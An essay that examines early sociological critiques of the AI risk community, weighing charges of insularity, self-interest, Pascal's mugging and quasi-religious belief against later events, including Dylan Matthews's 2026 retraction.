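# Which early sociological critiques of the AI risk community have aged well

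## The AI risk community in 2015–2018 and how to test a claim about motives

By the mid-2010s, the AI risk community was a loose set of researchers, donors and organisations that worked to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or funded that work. Between 2015 and 2018, a number of journalists, academics and technologists wrote critically about it. Many of them argued that its members feared AI because they belonged to a closed circle, wanted status and power, or followed a religion in all but name. These arguments are sociological critiques, meaning that they explain a belief by the social position, interests or psychology of the people who hold it.

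The critics also made claims about how the believers would behave and how far the technology could go. Enough has happened by December 2026 to check many of these claims. A critic may be right about the believers' behavior but wrong about the technology, so each claim needs to be checked separately.

### What the community believed

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It need not be conscious or malicious. *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, made the term widely known.

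An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI improving AI. The argument is that once a program can do its designers' work, it can design a better successor, which can design a better one still. This process might run at the speed of electronics and leave human engineers far behind.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Permanent ruin covers futures in which people survive but can never recover what they lost.

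Critics usually met these ideas as a single argument. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, breaks Bostrom's version into six premises: (1) thinking minds exist; (2) the brain is ordinary matter, so engineers could in principle copy what it does; (3) many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level; (4) computers are still far from their physical limits; (5) an artificial mind would work on the time scale of electronics; and (6) whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself, since a more capable system is better at achieving them. If all six hold, the result is a runaway process. The danger comes from a further claim, that a mind picked from the many possible kinds would have no particular reason to share human values unless its designers built them in. People in the field call this the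 value alignment problem.

Cegłowski thought the argument was silly, and he called his own illustration of it, a joke-telling robot that kills everyone with laughter, a caricature. Even so, his list of premises is a fair guide to what an educated outsider would have heard in 2016. He didn't challenge the early premises and objected mostly to self-improvement and to the assumption that a very intelligent mind could keep very simple goals.

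### The people and the money

Holden Karnofsky gives the best account of how the community looked to a sceptic who later joined it. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was a leader of the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a memoir Open Philanthropy published in 2016, he recalls meeting people in 2007 who told him about Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They belonged to the rationalist community, which wrote mostly about how to reason well, on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Karnofsky enjoyed the community's habit of explaining the reasons for a belief and its preference for intense debate over politeness.

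Karnofsky did not trust it, though. He saw no impressive accomplishments and few endorsements from experts, and MIRI's staff seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Most of the MIRI supporters he met argued that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. This is a form of Pascal's mugging, an argument in which a huge stake outweighs a tiny probability. He later noted that the term came from MIRI, which consistently opposed such arguments, and that its key staff generally put the chance of their main scenarios at no less than 1% or 10%.

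Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, developed partly among the same people. LessWrong ran a contest for the best article on efficient charity in late 2010. Two of the movement's organisations, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, went full-time in 2012, and the name "effective altruism" became prominent in 2013.

Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release, found its message close to what MIRI had been saying without much success, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that a value alignment problem existed. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico, and a broadly worded open letter followed. The same month the entrepreneur Elon Musk pledged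 $10 million, which *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) described as funding a global programme to keep AI beneficial to humanity. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which already had Musk as an adviser, reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics (CSER, 2015). By July, Musk and Open Philanthropy were funding a £1 million grant to the Cambridge centre and to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, according to *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015).

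OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory, announced its founding on 11 December 2015. OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to generate a financial return. Musk and the investor Sam Altman were co-chairs. The backers, who included both men, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". In 2016 Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the subject a major priority for Open Philanthropy. That September, in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called it "a major case where the community was early to highlight an important issue".

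Critics could easily find evidence of a closed circle. Musk advised one institute, donated to three and co-chaired OpenAI. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had moved from the Oxford institute to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a real but relatively minor influence on his views, though he was hardly the best judge of that. But the circle also reached into mainstream machine learning through two of the field's leading figures, Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's research director, and Yoshua Bengio, who was an adviser.

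### What a claim about motives can show

Even if the critics were entirely right about the people in the AI risk community, the textbook view is that nothing would follow about AI. Thinking otherwise is called the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonising skin disease. That may be true, but anyone who wants to reject Marx's claims about alienation still has to find something wrong with his reasons.

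The textbook answer is too quick, because a belief's origins sometimes do matter. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, the belief has no justification, and most people would say the same of a mother's high opinion of her son if she would hold it whatever he did. Kahane gives such arguments two premises: that some process explains why the person believes the claim, and that this process does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, which is weaker than saying it is false. The first, causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the bad influence must leave no room for good reasons. A person may start to worry about AI out of vanity and then find an excellent argument for worrying.

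Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a belief's unreliable source is rarely evidence that the belief is false. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is unreliable, but it is still right half the time. A source counts against a claim only if it is anti-reliable, meaning wrong much more often than right, and few sources are. Klement considers it legitimate to discuss motives when the argument for a claim is that many clever people believe it, and that the best explanation is that they have noticed something. People often argue this way, and a critic may answer that conformity or wishful thinking explains the belief just as well. This reply removes that argument for the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false.

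Bayes' rule makes the point exact. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, new evidence multiplies the odds by a single number:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and the evidence is that a certain group of people believes it. Suppose also, for illustration, that someone starts out giving the claim a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. If the group is three times as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false, the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 9,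 and the probability rises to 25%. If the group would believe the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

| Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability after | What the group's belief is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% | Some evidence for the claim |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 | about 14% | Motives explain much of the belief, but not all |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% | Nothing either way |
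| 1/3 | 1 to 27 | about 4% | Evidence against, from an anti-reliable group |

If a reader had trusted the group, a completely successful critique of its motives therefore lowers their estimate from 25% back to 10%, where it was before the group testified. To lower it further, the critic needs either the last row or an argument about AI. Saying that the group has a taste for outlandish ideas isn't enough, because the claim's outlandishness is already part of the reason for starting at 10%.

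The same arithmetic shows why insularity matters. If two people reach the belief independently, each with a ratio of 3, the ratios multiply to 9 and the probability rises to 50%. If the second person adopted the belief from the first, the probability stays at 25%. A group can become insular without anyone being dishonest. People who find an argument weak tend to leave, so after a few years the group consists of those it persuaded, whether or not the argument was good.

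Karnofsky's change of mind shows this reasoning applied to the sceptics. Until about 2012, he treated the silence of experts as the most important fact about MIRI. He reasoned that experts would have endorsed its arguments if they were sound, and since few did, they presumably knew of some strong objection. Then he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. According to the longer Open Philanthropy account, their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question or afraid of appearing unserious, and did not necessarily have any concrete objection. They would have kept quiet whether or not the arguments were sound, so their silence had a ratio near 1. This removed a reason to doubt the arguments, but he still needed grounds to believe them. One was the growing excitement around reinforcement learning (training by reward), which seemed to make systems that act on their own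 easier to build than he had assumed. His picture of expert opinion rested largely on friends and their colleagues, which is weak evidence about a whole field.

Kahane observes that debunking stories can exist for both sides of a dispute, and they do in the dispute over AI risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classifies kinds of doubt about AI risk, looks for their root causes and suggests ways to reduce such doubt among AI researchers. Those causes could all be real without making AI any more dangerous.

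The community had a rule for these cases before the critiques appeared. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), "If technical arguments exist, they get priority." This could be seen as convenient for the founder of MIRI, but he also conceded that where clear-cut evidence is missing, people need to consider where an idea came from and distrust those with suspect motives who offer only their own authority. In 2015 nobody could run an experiment on superintelligence. Those who warned about it had arguments that anyone could inspect, but turning those arguments into a probability took a good deal of judgement, and readers were entitled to ask who was exercising it.

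Cegłowski took this route openly. He separated the inside view, which takes arguments on their merits, from the outside view, which judges a claim by the kind of group or case it resembles. In his example, visitors in robes may have an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming, but a sensible person still concludes that they belong to a cult. But the verdict depends on the comparison chosen. Idle Words opens with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. They were also clever people with a strange worry about the end of the world, yet Cegłowski calls their concern legitimate. The dispute was over whether the AI risk community looked more like the physicists or the people in robes, and the outside view could not settle it.

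### Testing a claim after ten years

A fair test starts with the exact wording and date, since both can change. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the laboratory's press release the day it came out. In that release, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's site now ends "as possible", omitting "safely". The 2015 version is the right one for judging the founders against their promises.

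Next, we use the likelihood ratio again to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One such claim is that the people who warned about AI really wanted power. The founding of a rich laboratory fits this claim, but someone who honestly feared careless rivals might have founded one too, and the laboratory gave roughly that reason in its announcement. The founding is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Occasions when caution would have lost the laboratory money or its lead are much stronger evidence, because we would expect the two motives to lead to different conduct.

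It makes sense to look at what happened and reach a verdict only after that. A claim has held up if events up to December 2026 matched it, and failed if they contradicted it. It is mixed if part of it came true or if good evidence points in both directions. A claim about what somebody wanted deep down is untestable if it implies nothing about what they would do, because an outsider then has no way to check it.

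A claim can be reasonable when it is made and still prove false, as with the worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A critic can also be right by luck. In 2015 OpenAI's founders described the systems of the day as having "impressive but narrow capabilities" and found it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, so a writer who doubted in 2016 that it was near was not ignoring an obvious fact. If that doubt proved wrong, it still counts as a failed claim.

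The essays that can be tested this way are the prominent ones, which are not a random sample of what critics thought. People remember an essay because it was funny, its author was well known, or later events made it look prophetic or foolish. A tally of verdicts on these essays is therefore a poor guide to how often sociological critics in general are right.

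## The charge of insularity and self-interest

### The conference at Google

Dylan Matthews, a journalist at the news site Vox, admired effective altruism. In the summer of 2015 he attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. In his report, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he credited GiveWell with pushing philanthropy toward evidence and wrote that the idea behind the movement had already saved lives.

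Matthews spent the rest of the report warning that the movement was "very white, very male" and dominated by technology workers, and that its growing interest in AI reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members". He wrote that computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He also worried that a movement built on charities that mainly promote other charities could become very good at expanding itself without helping many people.

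The charge rests on effective altruists' promise to choose causes on the evidence, whatever their own tastes. If a charity's malaria nets don't work, the malaria figures will eventually show it. Nobody could check AI risk work that way in 2015, so members had to rely on arguments and on each other's judgement, and people with similar training tend to miss the same flaws. Matthews added that the argument he kept hearing could survive any amount of doubt because the stakes were so large. If a group already enjoys a kind of work and has an argument for it that no evidence can defeat, it will probably do that work whether or not it is useful.

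### Multiplying by 10^52

The argument runs on expected value, meaning the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The Vox article sets out the numbers. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone who had lived by 2015 will make up 0.0036% of it. Bostrom went further and supposed that people learn to travel between the stars and to run human minds on computers. He put the possible future at 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. The value of any reduction in the risk of extinction is then:

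expected lives saved = 10^52 × cut in the probability of extinction

Matthews imagined a gift of $1,000 to MIRI and tried two guesses at what it might achieve. The first and last rows below show those guesses, and the middle row shows the break-even point between them.

| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 10^-17 | 10^35 |
| 10^-52 | 1 |
| 10^-65 | 10^-13 |

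This is a brilliant donation on the first guess, but on the last it saves only a ten-trillionth of a life. No study could show which guess is closer to the truth, and Matthews wrote that such probabilities are "literally just made up". Bostrom's own arithmetic supports the complaint about false precision. In the passage that Vox quotes, he gives his estimate only a 1% chance of being right and assumes a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His inputs actually give 10^30, which is ten billion times larger, yet the argument reads the same with either number.

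Matthews then imagined a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 for a magic spell. The wizard is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply even a tiny chance that he isn't by 10^52 future lives, you should pay him. This is known as Pascal's mugging, and Matthews concluded that the same logic could be used to defend just about anything.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex was popular in the rationalist community, answered within days. His *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) is about the smaller of the two guesses, which he read as 10^-66, counting one zero too many. He described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when, in the same second, he is sucked up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. This happens in a year when Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie for the presidency and the researcher wins the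 lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the odds of all that at about 10^-65. He argued that anyone who says a donation to AI safety has a smaller chance of working than this has no feel for what the number means.

He was right about the number, and Matthews's objection has a second problem. An expected value calculation averages over the guesses, so a donor doesn't need to know which one is correct. A donor who gives each of Matthews's two guesses a 50% chance gets 5 × 10^34 expected lives, half the higher answer. The argument would fail only if the donor were nearly certain that the true figure is below 10^-52.

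But Alexander's defence would also justify paying the wizard. If nobody can honestly assign a probability as low as 10^-52, the donor should give $10 to him and to any other wizard who makes the same offer. The objection is also stronger if the donation might do harm. Matthews had noted that the obvious way to work on the problem was to do more AI research, which might itself bring on the catastrophe. If a donor thinks a gift is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by 10^-17, its expected value is zero. Even a tiny difference between those two probabilities would produce an astronomical expected gain or loss, and nobody in 2015 could measure a difference that small. Alexander's post doesn't deal with this case.

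A better reply was that the probabilities weren't tiny. Alexander wrote that the AI risk movement didn't depend on Pascal's mugging and rarely used it. Other effective altruists pointed out that the typical AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050. Robert Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, had already compared work on AI risk to volunteering in a US presidential campaign. He put a volunteer's chance of changing the result between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and people don't usually consider campaigning a case of Pascal's mugging.

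A rough calculation can test this reply. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. Counting only the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2015, it would save 700,000 expected lives at about $1,400 each, less than the few thousand dollars per life then estimated for GiveWell's best charities, such as those providing malaria nets. If the cut is 1 in a million instead, each life costs about $140,000, far more than through those charities. So the case for AI safety doesn't have to rely on 10^52 future people, but its supporters then have to defend their guess about effectiveness, because changing it by a factor of a hundred reverses the conclusion.

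Matthews's claim that the case rested on Pascal's mugging is therefore partly right. None of those who replied denied that people at the conference had argued this way, and he described it as the common response when he raised doubts. But the community's better-known thinkers rejected the argument, and their case didn't depend on it.

### Crawford on who is afraid

In June 2016 the New York Times published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, an essay by Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher. Crawford was interested in why technology workers feared AI, whereas Matthews had asked why they wanted to spend charitable money on it. She wrote that warnings from people such as Musk and Bostrom had drawn millions of dollars and inspired a string of conferences, and that this "hand-wringing" distracted from discrimination that engineers were already building into working systems.

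In the New York Times, she described how Google's photo app labelled pictures of black people as gorillas and Nikon's camera software wrongly detected blinking in photos of Asian people. She also cited ProPublica's finding that software for predicting which defendants would reoffend was twice as likely to wrongly mark black defendants as higher risk as it was white defendants. The company that made the software kept its formulas secret, so judges had little way to understand its scores.

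Crawford argued that such cases were neglected because the loudest voices in the debate belonged to affluent white men. For them, she wrote, perhaps "the biggest threat is the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already faced bias had more immediate things to fear.

Crawford's charge differs from Matthews's because nobody in her account gains anything from the belief. People worry first about what could hurt them. Software that misjudges defendants or job applicants seldom misjudges a rich white man, so the first AI that alarms him may well be one that could outrank him. This is a plausible explanation of where people direct their attention, but it is hardly evidence against the danger, since someone with no urgent problems is also free to notice a remote threat that is real. Crawford's "perhaps" suggests she knew she was guessing about other people's minds.

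The documented harms don't depend on that guess. In October 2016 Crawford made much the same case in the journal Nature with the law professor Ryan Calo, this time without relying on the race or wealth of the people who were worried. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations but advised doctors to send asthma patients home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the program's training records as people who needed further care. Doctors have good reason to want to know about an error like that, whatever other people fear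 about future AI. Whether those fears took money or attention from such work is a factual question that can be answered without considering who held them.

### What the replies left standing

Wiblin disputed the self-interest charge in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (December 2015). He wrote that the first people to worry about AI were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists had been relatively slow to share the concern. He himself had been studying genetics and economics. He also argued that the belief didn't flatter those who held it. Many became anxious and despondent because there might be no solution and most of them felt unqualified to look for one. Almost everyone he knew who was especially worried had previously expected to do good in some other cause, such as poverty or factory farming.

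The point about mathematicians and philosophers corrects a detail in Matthews's account, but they too had found a cause that valued their skills. The last point is about Wiblin's acquaintances, whose independence was in question. A commenter under his post passed on a better argument, which was that the money in computer science was in ordinary companies. A graduate who wanted profit and glory would have done better to believe in taking a high salary and giving part of it away, which effective altruists already admired. In 2015, at least, financial self-interest was a poor reason to take up AI safety research.

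Wiblin also argued more generally that if chefs and musicians were worried about AI and computer scientists were not, nobody would find the chefs more convincing because they had nothing to gain. If critics dismiss experts as self-interested and everyone else as ignorant, nobody's judgement can count against them. This argument works against critics who give interested experts no weight at all. But it is reasonable to give those experts less weight than experts with nothing at stake, and to give the most weight to experts whose own careers would suffer if the public became alarmed. Few experts whose careers were at risk in this way had spoken up by 2015. If the charge of self-interest was right, they would mostly stay quiet, and if it was wrong, a good number would eventually come forward.

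Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, were more conciliatory. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, they wrote that effective altruists who focused on AI were a minority and that dismissing the suffering of the poor was "not defensible". They accepted that the movement could be more diverse, said their organisation had a full-time member of staff working on inclusivity, and saw some truth in Matthews's complaint that effective altruists were self-congratulatory. None of this addressed the arithmetic. If 10^52 lives really are at stake and each counts equally, global poverty is negligible by comparison. Hutchinson and her colleague replied that helping poor people also improves the long-term future, because healthier people become better educated and more productive. That is a good reason to value the work, but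 it doesn't show that the work could matter as much as 10^52 lives.

The next day, in *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), Alexander argued that AI only seemed to dominate the movement because everyone else ignored it. He estimated that the world spent less than $5 million a year on AI risk, so telling a donor to give to AI meant saying that it deserved more than 1/10,000th of the money. In a survey of 813 effective altruists, 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. The survey is decent evidence about 2015, but it can't test Matthews's claim that the movement was "becoming more and more" about AI, because a single survey can't show a trend.

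To show how small the field was, Alexander bet that more than a tenth of all living AI risk researchers had been to the weekly dinner parties of one friend, whose table sat six. He meant this as a defence, but it also describes the closed circle that Matthews was complaining about. A field whose members socialise this closely may contain very few independent opinions.

The movement also became less open to the press. Matthews could quote people freely because the 2015 conference was on the record for journalists, and he later wrote that the organisers changed this rule for every later event because of him. Many conferences restrict reporters, so this is only weak evidence of insularity.

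### The retraction of 2026

Matthews described effective altruism in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022) as "more powerful and more idiosyncratic" than the movement he had first met. He withdrew his main criticism four years later, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

Matthews changed his mind partly because of the careers of people he had talked to at Google. Chris Olah, then working on AI at Google, more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews had thought they were making a bad bet,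 but in his words it "paid off more than I could have possibly imagined".

He blames two habits of thought, one of which was trust in mainstream institutions. He had reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. None of that was happening, so he relaxed. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. Karnofsky had also once been reassured by the lack of warnings.

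Matthews's other mistake was a distaste for anything that resembled "futurism". He thought of himself as a grumpy empiricist. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outwit people required him to imagine too much. In 2015 the case for such a machine did rest largely on reasoning and extrapolation, which he still considers an unreliable way to predict the future, even though it happened to work "shockingly well" this time.

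Matthews also concludes that we should trust this particular community much more, but the support for that is thinner. He cites two forecasters from the community, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for AI in 2025 were very accurate, except that they mostly underestimated the companies' revenue. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. These results are impressive, but they concern the pace of progress and spending, and someone can forecast those well without being good at forecasting catastrophe. These forecasters also come to mind because they did well. Matthews half concedes this when he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose predictions he describes as speculation "going badly wrong".

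Matthews retracts less than his opening suggests. He says he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously and improve quickly. He does not say that he should have adopted anyone's exact view of the danger, and he notes that the people he met disagreed about it then and still do. He still doubts that AI will soon run robot factories in the desert, and he doesn't think annual economic growth of 30% is the most likely outcome. He says nothing about Pascal's mugging, the movement's demographics or its members' class interests.

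The careers he describes are mixed evidence about motives. They show that Olah, Askell and Shlegeris were right to expect AI to become important. They also show that people who bet on AI early could gain a great deal of influence, roughly as someone who suspected them of self-interest would have predicted. But most of that reward wasn't visible in 2015, so it can't easily explain why they made the bet.

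Matthews now has an interest of his own, since he discloses that he works for Open Philanthropy under its new name. His job does not seem to be in AI, as YesPress' *Dylan Matthews*, a short profile, places him at its Abundance and Growth Fund. Still, by the standard he applied to others in 2015, readers should discount what he says about a cause his employer funds. This only slightly weakens his case, because anyone can look up what Olah and Askell went on to do.

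His old worry that work on AI risk might hasten the disaster also goes unmentioned. henryaj, a blogger who had joined the movement in 2013, raised it in a reply, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. If the people who foresaw powerful AI also helped it arrive sooner, their foresight would have done harm as well as good, and the critic would have been wrong in 2015 about the technology but right about the danger of working on it.

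### The claims that can be tested

Crawford's explanation is that Musk fears an apex predator because he has never faced discrimination. Nobody can check this about Musk himself, but it implies a prediction about other people. If fear of superintelligence comes from a sheltered life, people with less sheltered lives should mostly not share it, even after hearing the arguments. The other charges can be turned into predictions in the same way.

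| Claim | Made by | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI was too speculative to deserve this much concern | Matthews, who withdrew it in 2026 | Rapid progress toward AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work |
| Concern about AI reflects the interests of a narrow group of technology workers | Matthews | Experts with nothing to gain, or something to lose, come to share it |
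| Affluent white men fear superintelligence because nearer harms miss them | Crawford | Women, poorer people and minorities worry about it as much |
| AI is displacing global poverty within effective altruism | Matthews | Money and effort for poverty hold steady or grow |
| Fear of future AI draws attention away from present harms | Crawford; Crawford and Calo | Attention to both rises together |
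| Work on AI risk may bring the catastrophe closer | Matthews | People who feared AI slowed its development, or had no effect on its speed |

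## The charge that AI risk is a religion

Matthews and Crawford explained concern about AI by the work, wealth and race of the people who held it. Other critics in the same years called this concern a religion. The comparison was easy to make because the people who held it expected an enormously powerful being that would either save humanity or destroy it.

A critic who calls AI risk a religion may mean that its ideas resemble religious ideas, that people hold them because they need what religion offers, or that no evidence could change believers' minds. Even a perfect resemblance would not by itself make the belief less reasonable. The other two charges are more serious, because they imply that people would keep the belief even if it were false.

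### Judgment day and the Basilisk

In a 2016 blog post, *Future of AI 5*, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence compared the beliefs of people he called Singularians to a religion. He described the singularity they awaited, here meaning the start of an intelligence explosion, as their day of judgment. Their heaven was immortality through "brain uploading", or copying a mind into a computer, and their hell was death by killer robot. In his comparison, the faith also had overlords, though nobody knew yet whether they would be kind, and prophets who held high office in leading companies and universities.

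Lawrence didn't mind what people believed in private. He objected when leaders became so absorbed in the afterlife that they neglected their duties in this life. His example was DeepMind, an AI company whose purchase by Google had come with warnings of doom. Its first misstep was a more mundane one. It made an agreement with a London hospital over the data of 1.6 million patients, and nobody consulted the patients. Lawrence also told readers to allow for his own temperament, admitting that he might be a contrarian. He isn't religious, but when he joined the British Humanist Association, he found its welcome pack so preachy that he felt alienated.

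Such critics could find plenty to cite in Bostrom's book. In a passage that Idle Words quotes, he represents all the joy of one future life as a teardrop and writes that "the happiness of these souls" could refill the oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

Scholars of religion had noticed the pattern earlier. Robert Geraci used the name Apocalyptic AI for ideas he found in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019), its followers divide the world into mind and body, feel trapped in slow and mortal bodies, expect a glorious new world of computation, and hope to enter it by uploading their minds. Geraci traces these ideas to Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. The description fits Kurzweil well but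 fits the AI risk community less well, because its members argued that the new world could easily be lethal, and someone can think so without wanting to be uploaded.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, studied a stranger case, Roko's Basilisk. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, would punish people who had failed to help create it. It could punish even the dead, by using their data to build perfect simulations of them. Merely knowing about this possibility could expose a reader to punishment. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the subject within about four hours, and the ban lasted more than five years. He wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which he considered reason enough for a ban even if the idea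 was false, as he hoped.

The Basilisk resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward or punishment is infinite. Singler treats it as implicit religion, a scholarly term for secular beliefs and practices that take religious forms. She does not try to debunk the belief, and wrote in the abstract of her conference paper that she "will not debate the logic, or validity" of the thought experiment. In both that paper and the published version, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), she was interested that a forum which derided religion had returned to religious stories and arguments.

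Singler also recorded that forum members dismissed the Basilisk as bad reasoning, a fairy tale or a ploy to raise donations for MIRI. Her study is good evidence that an atheist forum could reinvent hell and frighten some of its readers, but it doesn't show how many believed in the Basilisk. Later writers have been less careful. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, ranks the Basilisk above a registered church of AI in size and influence without giving a count of its believers.

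Religious language is even weaker evidence, because people who don't fear AI use it too. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, quotes a traveller who credited the algorithm's blessing for an empty row of seats on a long flight. Journalists also supply some of the vocabulary. In another essay, excerpted in RealClearReligion's *The Language of Transhumanists Is Eerily Religious. Why?* (2017), Singler notes that the media regularly anoint Kurzweil a prophet.

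The resemblance to religion is weak evidence against AI risk. Anyone who warns of human extinction has to talk about the end of the world, say that time is short and ask for help, whether or not the warning is true. Warnings of nuclear war and climate catastrophe have the same features, and people commonly call those apocalyptic too. If true and false warnings are equally likely to sound biblical, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the resemblance should not change a reader's estimate of the risk.

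### Four ways to live forever

Cegłowski made the claim about psychological need in his October 2016 talk, under the heading "Religion 2.0". He argued that even committed atheists can talk themselves into the comforts of faith by imagining that people will build a machine that can do everything God can. In his account, the machine is all-knowing and all-powerful, and it is either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how carefully the programmers did their work. He thought these arguments are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts.

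As evidence, he counted four routes to immortality. A friendly AI could invent medical nanotechnology, tiny machines that would keep the body young. It could scan brains, including those in frozen heads, and run them on a computer. It could rebuild the dead from video, records and other people's memories. Finally, if we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups and may be open to persuasion.

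Wishful thinking is a good explanation of why people would hope for superintelligence, but a poor one of why they would fear it, because it usually leads people to expect what they want. Someone who longs for eternal life has a motive to believe that superintelligence will come soon and be kind, but the AI risk community thought that making it kind was the hard part.

A defender of Cegłowski could answer that religions frighten people as well as comfort them, and that there is some comfort in being one of the few people who can save the world. Singler, as Geraci and Robinson summarise her, traces both the hope and the fear to anxiety. She may be right, but if anxiety explains hope and fear equally well, neither can count as evidence against her explanation.

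Epstein has revived the argument from need. He borrows the phrase "denial of death" from the psychologist Ernest Becker and applies it to technologists who would rather not accept that they are mortal. Kurzweil takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day in the hope of surviving until the machines arrive. Epstein expects readers to object that such people don't mean what they say seriously, so he introduces Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon who runs a health supplement company and regards the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as "the same thing". But Kurzweil and Cannon look forward to the singularity, so we can learn little from them about people who were trying to prevent a catastrophe.

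Cegłowski also said that anyone persuaded by AI risk must accept a set of other beliefs, including nanotechnology, resurrection and the colonisation of the galaxy. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered him point by point. It pointed out that a person can worry about AI and still think that galactic expansion is a waste of money or that molecular nanotechnology is impossible. It also called the idea that we live in a simulation "deeply questionable".

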